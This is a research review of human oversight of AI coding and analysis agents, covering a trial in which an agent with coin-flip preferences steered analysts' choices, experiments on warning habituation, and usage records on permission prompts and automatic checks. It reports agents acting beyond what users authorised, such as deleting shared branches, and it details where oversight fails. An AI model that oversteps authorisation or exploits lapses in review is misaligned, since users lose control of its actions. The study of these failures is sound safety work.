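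Such exchanges were unusual, because the agent normally spoke first. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, a German commentary on the trial, that on 77% of the decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. On 39% of them the analyst never took a position or asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option. Cornelißen compares this to *anchoring*, the tendency for a first suggestion to pull later judgements towards it, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974.

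### From four choices to a recommendation

The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation, but its direct influence there was much weaker. About 54% of analysts recommended extending the service when the agent favoured extending it, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing it. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated the effect at 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). A rough calculation from that *p*-value gives a range from just below zero to about 35 points, so the effect could be negligible or large.

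By the time analysts reached the recommendation, they had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, which left less room for argument. But the earlier coin flips had helped produce that estimate. Among analysts who recommended either extending or discontinuing the service, the agent's assigned preferences on the four methods alone predicted 82% of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues had not committed to this exploratory analysis in advance, so the 82% is less certain than the 86%.

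The trial also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend something that conflicted with their own estimate. The effect was 23 points but again not significant (*p* = 0.110), so there is little evidence that the analysts ignored their own numbers. Someone reading their reports could have checked whether each recommendation followed from its estimate and found nothing wrong.

A plan for the same analysis would have a similar structure, with "measure yield per hectare" perhaps listed near the top as a technical detail and the decision that looks important at the end. A principal who skims the methods and concentrates on the conclusion is focusing on the part where their attention makes the least difference.

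Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, as Cornelißen points out. This is a weakness, because researchers register a plan in advance so that they can't choose the calculation that gives the most striking result. The late registration can't account for the main finding. Even if those 17 had followed the agent every time, the other 33 would have had to follow it about 79% of the time to produce an average of 86%. The late registration matters more for results near the threshold of significance, because a small change in method could move them across it.

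### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, the analysts explained why they had chosen each option, without being able to look back at their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions correctly. However, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

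Several press reports overstated this by treating it as a kind of mind control. Someone who finds an argument convincing will naturally give it as their reason, wherever they heard it. The agent had made the best case for the option it favoured, so an analyst who would have chosen that option anyway might have offered some of the same arguments. The analysts also had to say why they had chosen an option, not who had suggested it, so leaving out the agent doesn't amount to denying its influence. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

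The explanations are still a poor guide to what happened. A manager reading them would find competent reasons for each choice and no sign that the analyst might have defended the opposite choice equally well if the coin had landed differently. Asking the analysts how sure they were wouldn't help either. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (willing to stake their professional reputation), those who followed the agent on all four methods averaged 71, and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73.

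### Was it reasonable to follow the agent?

Another 11 analysts did the same task without AI. Reviewers who didn't know which analyses had involved AI found serious mistakes of method or coding in 6 of their 11 analyses (55%), compared with 3 of the 50 done with the agent (6%). The analysts without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 65. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) and the site's longer report both include these differences.

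A difference this large in the rate of serious mistakes is very unlikely to be due to chance, though with 11 people the true rate without AI could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. A bigger problem is that the 11 apparently chose to work without AI. The coin flips decided only what the agent favoured, so people with and without an agent may have differed in skill or motivation. The comparison therefore only suggests that the agent improved the work. The evidence for the effect of the agent's preferences is stronger because those were randomly assigned.

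If the agent did prevent that many mistakes, the analysts had good reason to rely on its code. Many of them may have extended that trust to its opinions about method. This was sensible given what they knew, because an assistant that handles statistics well might be expected to judge statistical methods well too. But the agent's skill at writing code gave no information about which measure of productivity the board would prefer, and in this trial a coin flip determined the agent's opinion.

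The argument itself was also weaker evidence than it seemed. An advocate who would have argued just as well for the other side gives a listener little reason to change their mind, because the listener has heard only one side. The analysts couldn't know that this agent was such an advocate, but they could have asked it for the best opposing argument. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents offer this unprompted.

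An analyst with no preference between two sound options loses nothing by accepting either, but the board might. A cooperative whose members are short of money may care about yield relative to costs, while one that is short of land may care about yield per hectare. The board's instruction didn't say which measure mattered, so the agent chose one, and the analyst passed the result on under their own name. The board's intent can be misread this way even when every person and program involved has done competent work. The trial can't show how often this would happen, because the board was invented and had no real preferences.

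The trial used a single task with synthetic data, and the participants knew statistics but not farming. The agent was also instructed to take a side, so an ordinary agent may be less persuasive. But an ordinary agent may never mention that there were other options, in which case the user would follow its choice by default, with even less chance to object.

### Missed errors and unnoticed choices

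In the coin-flip trial, the analysts accepted one of two sound options without much sign that they had weighed the other. Missing an error means accepting something that a fully informed reviewer would reject, and neither option was wrong. The 86% is therefore not a rate of missed errors, and the trial doesn't belong with the studies in which people failed to catch an AI's errors. Cornelißen observes that a review that looks only for errors won't detect this problem. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, worries for the same reason about analyses that look sound but depend on choices their author "barely considered".

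Expertise seems to help people find and fix errors. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent for a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, which meant they finished less of the test. Similarly, Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers fixed hidden defects far more often than beginners, and Anthropic's research on Claude Code usage links knowledge of the subject to easier recovery from misunderstandings.

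It is less clear that expertise protects people from adopting an agent's preferences. In the coin-flip trial, the agent's influence on people did not reliably vary with their research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI. This is weak evidence that these factors don't matter, because the 50 participants were too few to detect modest differences and were fairly alike. All had passed a test of causal inference, and 90% called themselves proficient or expert, although just under a third had two years or less of experience as analysts. A trial that included beginners might find a larger gap between them and experts.

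A plausible reason for the difference is that experts can recognize mistakes. A statistician who sees a standard error computed wrongly can object to it. But when the agent proposes a method the statistician has used before, they know it is acceptable and may not consider alternatives. A complete novice would do no better, since they wouldn't know that another method existed.

Older research shows that experts can fail to catch software's errors and can be swayed by a number they are given. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used the software, though this result rests on very few people. In another study, researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered asking prices. The altered prices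 influenced the agents' valuations as much as those of undergraduates. The students admitted this, while the agents mostly said they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

A human colleague can influence an expert in the same way, but different colleagues have different preferences. In a separate check, Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigned preferences, and it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many analysts use one model and mostly accept what it suggests, their results will agree, and readers may mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

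Human researchers' analyses vary more than those of AI agents, and not always for good reasons. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) revisits a project in which many teams analysed the same data on whether immigration reduces support for social policy. A reanalysis of that project found that researchers' views on immigration were a major source of the differences between teams, because those views affected choices such as which countries and survey years to include. When two AI coding agents received instructions that included an anti-immigration view, each agent's average result hardly changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Some of the agents' individual choices changed, but not in the same directions as those of researchers with that view.

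That is reassuring for anyone worried that agents will bend results to please their users. It also means that someone who explains their outlook to an agent shouldn't assume it will make the choices they would have made. They have to read the choices themselves, and the important ones may look too technical to question. A company can't tell from its records how often this goes wrong, because when a user accepts the agent's method, the records look the same whether the user preferred it or never considered another.

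## Experiments on repeated warnings and permission requests

The analysts in the coin-flip trial had to make only four choices of method. Someone who works with a coding agent may answer dozens or even hundreds of permission prompts in a day, nearly all for harmless commands, and they probably don't read the last one as carefully as the first. People often call this approval fatigue, but tiredness is only one of at least three possible reasons why a person might stop reading, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

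### Why people stop reading

*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, as when someone stops hearing the hum of a fridge. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) explain it with a theory from 1970, in which the brain forms a model of a stimulus, compares each new stimulus with that model, and responds less when the two match. A permission prompt with the same box and buttons as the last fifty may match closely enough to weaken the response, even when the command inside it is new.

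Habituation is involuntary, and biologists have found it even in single-celled protozoa. Vance and colleagues distinguish habituation, which concerns what people notice, from habit, which concerns what they do. A user who no longer takes in the text of a prompt has habituated to it, whereas pressing Enter because that has always got the work moving again is a habit.

Tiredness is less selective. A person who has been working for hours responds more weakly to everything, including things they have never seen before.

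The other possibility is that people decide, quite sensibly, that reading isn't worth the time. Suppose a share *q* of prompts is dangerous, reading one takes time *t*, and a reader recognises a share *r* of the dangerous ones. Reading then pays only if a dangerous command would cost the user more than

*t* ÷ (*q* × *r*).

If reading a command takes five seconds, one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the user recognises half of those, the user spends an average of 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, reading for each dangerous command caught. The damage from a bad command in a test project with backups may well take less time than that to repair. A command that wipes a company's customer database will do far more harm than the loss of three hours.

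The three explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | After a rest | If prompts change their look | If dangerous prompts are rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Attention partly returns | Attention fades more slowly | People miss a dangerous prompt that looks like the others, even if they meant to stop it |
| Tiredness | Attention to everything returns | Little difference | Misses depend on how long someone has worked, not on how rare the danger is |
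| Reasoned decision | No difference | No difference, unless the new look is a sign of danger | People skip prompts, but start reading again if danger becomes common or costly |

*Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, a paper on how rewards lose their effect through repetition, lists two more regularities of habituation. A response fades faster when the stimulus comes more often, and also after several rounds of repetition and rest. If attention to permission prompts follows the same pattern, a break restores some of it, but the recovered attention fades sooner after each break.

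### Consent dialogs and brain scans

People may have learned to click "accept" long before they see a particular program's request. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, in 12 versions that differed in features such as the politeness of the request and the text on the buttons. Polite requests and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary lowered the rate of consent, although research in social psychology had suggested that politeness would make people more willing.

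Böhme and Köpsell think that years of having to accept licence agreements before installing software had trained users to accept any similar dialog. The more a dialog resembled a licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it, apparently without thinking. A polite, voluntary request looked different, so it didn't trigger the same automatic acceptance. Böhme and Köpsell used response times and visits to the help page to separate considered answers from automatic ones. They varied the wording of the dialog but not how many dialogs people had seen before, so they didn't test their explanation that training caused the result.

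Anderson, Vance and colleagues looked for habituation in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. They reported that activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply as people saw the same warnings again. It also dropped for pictures of ordinary software, though less. In a follow-up, the drop was already dramatic at the second showing, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015).

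The researchers concluded that people who disregard warnings aren't lazy or careless, because habituation is a natural consequence of how the brain works. The scans alone don't establish that, because someone can recognise a familiar warning at a glance, with little brain activity, and still obey it, as Vance and colleagues later acknowledged.

The follow-up, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015), also introduced a possible remedy, the *polymorphic* warning, which changes its appearance each time it is shown. Brain scans and recordings of mouse movements both suggested that people habituated to it less.

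Vance and colleagues then followed 15 people over a working week. Each person lay in a scanner at the same time each day for five consecutive days and rated the severity of warnings on a screen. Every day they saw 20 warnings four times in identical form, and another 20 in four different versions, such as one with a red background and one that jiggled. To check for tiredness, the researchers also mixed in pictures of ordinary software, some of them new each day, since a tired person should respond less to new pictures as well.

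During each three-second showing, participants' eyes came to rest on an average of 9.1 points on the first day and about 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. Vance and colleagues describe the benefit of changing the warnings as substantial. In the eye-tracking data, changing the warnings slowed the decline by about a third within a day and by about a fifth over the week, so people still habituated to them.

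### Three weeks of app permissions

Viewing 260 images a day inside a scanner is unusual, so Vance and colleagues also ran an experiment on participants' own phones. They built an app store, presented it as unconnected with their university, and asked students to install and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested.

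Participants were told to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions: to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. They had to pass a quiz on these permissions before they started. They had also read that they might lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

At the start, participants rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the 55 people whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, and the 47 whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning lowered the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7% in the first group and 1.2% in the second. Over the roughly 71 warnings each participant saw, this compounds to a drop in the odds of about 85% in the first group and 57% in the second.

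A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that someone would reject the next risky app. This fits habituation, although the estimate is imprecise and its 95% confidence interval just includes no effect. Tiredness is a poor explanation for people accepting risky apps, because they saw fewer than five warnings a day. Rarity of danger is also a poor explanation, because 37% of the warnings listed a risky permission.

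Nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app, so participants may have concluded that the danger wasn't real. Vance and colleagues reply that people who saw changing warnings and people who saw unchanging ones had the same harmless experience, yet the first group remained much more careful. That is a good argument against false alarms as the whole explanation. But half of the variations were animated, and animated warnings might look more alarming, in which case people may have rejected more safe apps too. The analysis covers only risky apps, so it shows how often people rejected those but not how often they rejected safe ones.

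The requested permissions changed with every app in both groups, but the repeated layout alone was enough for the first group's attention to fade. Vance and colleagues also review an online experiment in which people clicked through a rapid series of dialogs before the message changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In another experiment, people remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk was different.

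### Browser warnings that people heeded

Laboratory results like these had convinced many security researchers that warnings were close to useless. For *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested this belief by recording how users who had agreed to share their data responded to 25.4 million warnings in their own Chrome and Firefox browsers. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked past to reach the site.

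| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all the warnings about malicious and fake sites were correct, and people heeded most of them. People clicked past warnings about a site's identity much more often. Those warnings are often false alarms, caused by a mistake in how the owner set up the site, so this looks like a sensible response to experience.

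Some Firefox users also seem to have thought about the warnings they bypassed. To get past an identity warning, they had to open a second dialog, where a box to remember the exception permanently was ticked by default. In 21% of cases, the user unticked it. These users apparently wanted to visit the site but still had doubts about it.

Other details fit habituation. Chrome users clicked past the most common type of identity error 82% of the time and the least common of the three main types 57% of the time. They were also quicker with the common type, clicking past about half of those warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for the rarer type. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of warning fatigue. But the common error tends to appear on every visit to the same site, so many of these users may have recognised it and remembered that the site was fine.

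The click-through rate counts clicks per warning shown, so it depends on whether the browser saves exceptions. If someone leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times, Firefox saves the exception and shows only two warnings, which makes the rate 50%. Chrome showed the warning on every visit, so the same behaviour gave a rate of 90%.

We shouldn't expect users of coding agents to do as well as these browser users, because browsers on which a warning appeared showed only about two to four of each type in roughly five weeks. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (Böhme and Grossklags, 2011) treats attention as a scarce resource, so every unnecessary prompt leaves less of it for all the others. A company that adds a prompt doesn't bear that loss, so it has little reason to limit how many it adds.

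A browser warning fills the whole page and appears only after software has found a likely danger, so the user just has to take it seriously. A permission prompt looks the same whether the command is dangerous or harmless, so the user has to find any danger in the text.

Akhawe and Felt also explain why laboratories may make people look more careless than they are. In one experiment, 80% of Firefox users clicked past an identity warning on their bank's website, and more than 40% of all participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. In another, 53% of all participants continued past such a warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

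### One dangerous command in a coding session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with permission prompts for a coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked in an environment set up for the study. They knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

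Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error that puts the rate between about 11.5% and 15.7%. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of the automated check in its auto mode. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 commands that the check allowed. The testers and the check both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

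| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's, they should have caught about 16, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps some commands were harder for both people and software to recognize as dangerous. If so, human review would be a weak backup for the commands that the check misses.

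The sum also holds only if people would behave the same way when they knew about the check. They might read even less, like the students in Skitka's flight simulator, who paid less attention to their gauges when they had an automated aid.

### What the testers' result depends on

Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so repetition within the session can't be the main reason they missed them. They may have brought reflexes from earlier work, as Böhme and Köpsell suspected of their users, or they may not have understood the commands. Anthropic's post calls them "professional testers" in the text but "paid developers" in a chart caption, quoted by the technology blogger Simon Willison (2026), and the two groups could differ considerably in their knowledge of shell commands. The post gives no examples of the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how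 obvious the danger was.

Vance's participants also had to find a dangerous item in a short text, but they started at 87%. They had passed a quiz on which four permissions to refuse, while the testers had no such list and no particular reason to expect trouble. The experiments differ in many other ways, but the initial gap of 70 percentage points is much larger than the decline in either of them.

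Testers also had little to lose, because the project wasn't theirs. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do any harm. Judging by the browser studies, people would probably be more careful with their own work, though how much more is unknown. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems, where they have more reason to look.

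The drop from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence of declining attention than it appears, because Anthropic does not report randomizing the length of sessions or the position of the dangerous command. For example, 17 of every 100 testers might read every prompt while the other 83 read none. Careful readers work more slowly, so many of them might finish before their fiftieth prompt. If they made up only 5 of every 100 testers who got further, the catch rate would fall from 17% to 5% without anyone's attention changing. This may explain some of the observed decline. Harder commands late in the session probably don't explain it, since the automated check blocked the same share throughout.

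Even if attention did fall, the experiment can't show whether the cause was habituation, tiredness, or a reasoned decision to stop reading. Separating these causes would require giving some testers a break, changing the look of some prompts, or showing some testers dangerous commands more often. Each tester saw only one planted command, to keep them from catching on, so a rate of 13.6% could mean that about one tester in seven reads every prompt or that every tester reads about one prompt in seven. Training might help in the first case by getting more people to read the prompts, but in the second even the best reviewer would miss most dangerous commands.

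Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, or how often the check blocked harmless commands in this experiment. Claude Code's users reject 3% of prompts in general. If testers refused harmless commands at that rate, their sensitivity (*d′*) would be about 0.8, which is poor but better than most of the scores in the experiments on AI explanations. Testers would then have had some ability to recognise danger but needed a lot of evidence before they refused anything. The late decline might partly reflect a growing reluctance to refuse, which would lower the refusal rates for both harmless and dangerous commands, rather than a loss of the ability to tell them apart.

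The company also had an interest in the outcome, because the post announced that auto mode would become the default. That matters more for auto mode's 89% than for the testers' 13.6%. Auto mode's check is designed to block destructive and irreversible actions, which are presumably what a "clearly dangerous" command would involve, so the test suited it well. The testers' result depends less on the choice of commands, and subtler ones would probably have lowered their catch rate further.

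### From commands to plans

A plan usually arrives only once or a few times per task, so there is less repetition to dull the reader's attention than with command prompts. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be specific to the context in which it develops. A user who no longer reads command prompts might therefore still read a plan, especially if it appears at a different point in the work and in a different format. However, habituation can also spread between similar stimuli, and a company that puts the same "yes" button under both may encourage that.

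People may habituate to agents' plans even though each one describes a new task. In the phone experiment, the app permissions were different each time and people still habituated. Agents' plans often share a layout, with a heading, a numbered list and a confident closing line. Someone who has approved thirty of them may recognise the layout and skim the content.

A sensible person would probably also be more willing to read plans than single commands. Suppose a plan takes two minutes to read, one plan in twenty rests on a misreading, and the reader notices half of those misreadings. Reading is then worthwhile if an unnoticed misreading would waste more than 80 minutes, compared with nearly three hours in the example of the commands. These figures are invented, but misreadings are probably more common than catastrophic commands. Users do reject plans much more often than single commands.

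Most important, reviewing a plan is a different task from approving a command. A command that deletes a disk is dangerous whatever the user wanted, so someone who knows the command can recognise the danger without thinking about the project. A plan to build the wrong thing may contain no alarming step, and the principal can catch the error only by comparing the plan with what they wanted.

The closest evidence on plans and code comes from short sessions. Participants in He and colleagues' study judged only six plans each. The programmers who reviewed an agent's code for Dissanayake and colleagues got better over the session, but they were learning how their earlier solutions had performed. To measure approval fatigue with plans, researchers would need to give people long runs of plans for work they care about, including a few based on a misreading of the request, and randomly vary how many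 sound plans come before each flawed one.

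## Usage records from deployed coding agents

People who use coding agents at work see long runs of prompts and plans for projects they care about, and the companies that make the agents can count their answers. But nobody planted errors in these plans, so nobody knows how many of the approved ones were faulty.

### How often users approve single actions

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic reported 97%. Rejections had fallen by more than half, from 7 in 100 prompts to 3, but the group of people answering prompts may have changed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became available as a preview on 24 March and to all users on 10 July, and anyone who switched to it stopped seeing most prompts. Newer models may also have proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

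Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands. Records from automatic reviewers give some idea of how high the approval rate might be if every request were properly checked. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a restricted area called a sandbox and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model that can give this approval. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions within OpenAI, 720 would have required a person's approval, and the model approved 713 of them. Cursor, another maker of coding tools, has an automatic reviewer that blocks about 4% of the actions it checks (Gomes and McPeak, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*).

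One automatic reviewer rejects about 1% of requests and another about 4%, while Claude Code's users reject 3%. A 97% approval rate is therefore compatible with careful reading. The products send different actions for review, so this comparison doesn't show that users are reviewing well. The experiment with 1,053 testers is much stronger evidence of careless approval, because the researchers knew which commands were dangerous.

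Neither OpenAI's account nor Cursor's includes how often people reject permission requests or plans, so Anthropic's figures have no direct counterpart from another company.

### Permissions granted in advance

Many commands run without an approval prompt. Users can give standing permission for a type of command, or start a session in a mode that bypasses all prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and that 62% of users have used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% figure combines a drastic choice with one that may be sensible, since letting an agent run a code formatter without asking leaves more attention for riskier commands.

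Many standing permissions are much broader than that. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands. Anthropic puts rules that allow any shell command at 5%, and rules that allow any use of an interpreter such as Python, a program that runs whatever code it receives, at another 43%. The second kind is almost as broad as the first, because a Python script can also delete files or send data elsewhere. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether these two percentages refer to all active users or only to those who wrote rules. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one if the percentages refer to all active users, while about a quarter of active users did so if they refer only to those who wrote rules.

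Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the safeguards off. These people work at an AI company, so they probably knew the risks.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study, one software practitioner described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes bypassed them straight away. But interviewees would also accept a permission for one task or environment and refuse it for another, and three preferred agents to stay within a particular file or folder. A blanket rule for Python can't reflect these distinctions, because the user writes it before knowing which tasks it will apply to.

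Standing permissions can also hide a misreading that an approval prompt would have revealed. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a project's code. The agent found branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A user who read either command could have seen how the agent had interpreted the instruction, but with a broad enough standing permission, the user would never have seen the command.

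### What the rejected plans show

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, thirteen times the rate at which they reject permission prompts. This is the main evidence against rubber-stamping, and it shows that many users do more than press "yes". It is much harder to tell how many errors they catch.

If 5% of plans are faulty and users catch every one, those catches account for only 5 points of the 39% rejection rate, and users must also be rejecting about 36% of the sound plans. Caught errors could explain all the rejections only if at least 39% of plans were faulty. Either agents produce very many faulty plans, or a large share of the rejections have another cause.

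Users probably reject some plans only to refine them. Someone who likes a plan but wants one more test may well be recorded as rejecting it, so one task can produce several rejections. If users approve 61 of 100 plans, each for a different task, the rejection rate is 39% however the rejections are spread across those tasks. If 39 tasks had one rejection each, users accepted the first plan in only 22 of the 61 tasks. If 13 tasks had three rejections each, users accepted the first plan in the other 48, or nearly four fifths.

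The people who review plans may also be unusually careful, since many will have turned on plan mode because they wanted to discuss the work first. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to make their logs public. Agents finished and presented a plan 2,966 times, so at most about one session in six included a finished plan for the developer to review.

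That dataset provides the nearest independent check on Anthropic's 39%. Presenting a plan made up only 0.1% of the agents' steps, but it was the last step before 14.7% of user interruptions. Combined with the number of prompts and the overall interruption rate, these figures suggest that users interrupted after roughly a third to a half of all plans, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure. The range is wide because the interruption rate comes from Claude Code, which supplied about 69% of the sessions, and users of other agents may have interrupted less often. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often redirect an agent when it presents a plan, before it has changed any code.

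Neither source records why users rejected the plans. The closest evidence is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), for which Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions of its own work. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and to change the requirements in 5%. If people reject plans for similar reasons, few rejections happen because users changed their minds. But the 32% includes cases where users had forgotten to mention something as well as cases where the agent got something wrong, and people may interrupt work for different reasons than they reject a plan.

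Baumann and colleagues found that users push back after about 46% of prompts, usually once the agent has finished its turn. This figure can't be converted into a rate of misread intent either, because their "correction" category includes both correcting a misunderstanding and changing the requirements partway through a task. They also used a language model to assign the categories, and it matched the human labels in only 67 of 100 test cases.

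In one example, a user asked an agent to update a README, the file that introduces a software project, and the agent began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. This misreading was obvious, but users may never interrupt over a subtler one.

Users reject 39% of plans, but an overall rejection rate doesn't show how many of the 61% they approve are faulty. Users probably tell faulty plans from sound ones better than chance, since they presumably have reasons for sending plans back, but the records don't establish this.

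### How habits change with experience

People answer fewer approval prompts as they get used to an agent. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the agent's work in response to one message), compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

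Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent, from approving each action to letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions might rise even if people paid no more attention than before, because those who have turned off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic points out, and people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

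Interrupting also works only if the user is watching when the misreading becomes visible, as one user in the aquarium task happened to be. Agents don't often ask for clarification. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent stopped to do so in only about 3% of turns.

Experienced developers may do more to prevent misunderstandings. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises research in which more experienced developers were somewhat more likely to send planning messages before coding began. People who planned first also accepted more of the agent's output, but an acceptance rate can't show whether planning brought the output closer to what they wanted or made them less critical of work they had helped to plan.

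### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared what happened after people approved an agent's actions with what happened after software approved them. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, with 0 for something easily reversed in the user's own workspace, 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

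In manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm that was rated 7 or higher for severity and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This wasn't a randomised comparison, and including only flagged sessions could by itself create a gap. Suppose serious harm occurs in 20 of every 10,000 sessions in both modes, and the safety system flags all 20. If it flags 317 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of those contain serious harm. If it flags 833 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because they run longer and contain more suspicious-looking activity, the share is 2.4%. The two modes would then be equally safe, despite the difference among flagged sessions. Comparing their safety requires the rate of harm among all sessions, which Anthropic doesn't report.

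Users also chose their own mode. In March, Anthropic warned that auto mode was not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Anyone who followed this advice would have done their most dangerous work in manual mode, so serious harm would have been more likely there even if they reviewed the work well. The gap at lower levels of severity is some evidence that this doesn't explain the whole difference, but people who kept manual approval may have differed in other ways.

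A person may not have approved every action in the "manually approved" sessions. In manual mode, broad standing permissions let some commands run without a prompt, while auto mode sets those permissions aside so that its check can examine the commands. Some of the harmful commands may have run under a rule allowing Python, so part of the gap could come from commands that nobody saw.

The ratings are hard to assess because Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions or how often human graders agreed with the model. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode prevents harm that manual approval lets through, but it can't show how much.

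It also covers only a small part of misread intent. An agent that builds the wrong feature in a user's own project may count as harmless on this scale, even if it wastes a lot of time. Automatic checks also have trouble judging whether a user has consented. Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without mentioning overwriting the project's history, and would know whether they had meant to allow that.

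### Expertise and recovery from trouble

Knowing the subject seems to help people get what they want from an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model rated each user's expertise in the task rather than their programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce would count as an expert.

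A session counted as a *verified success* if a model judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or saved work. Novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. These figures are adjusted for the type of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

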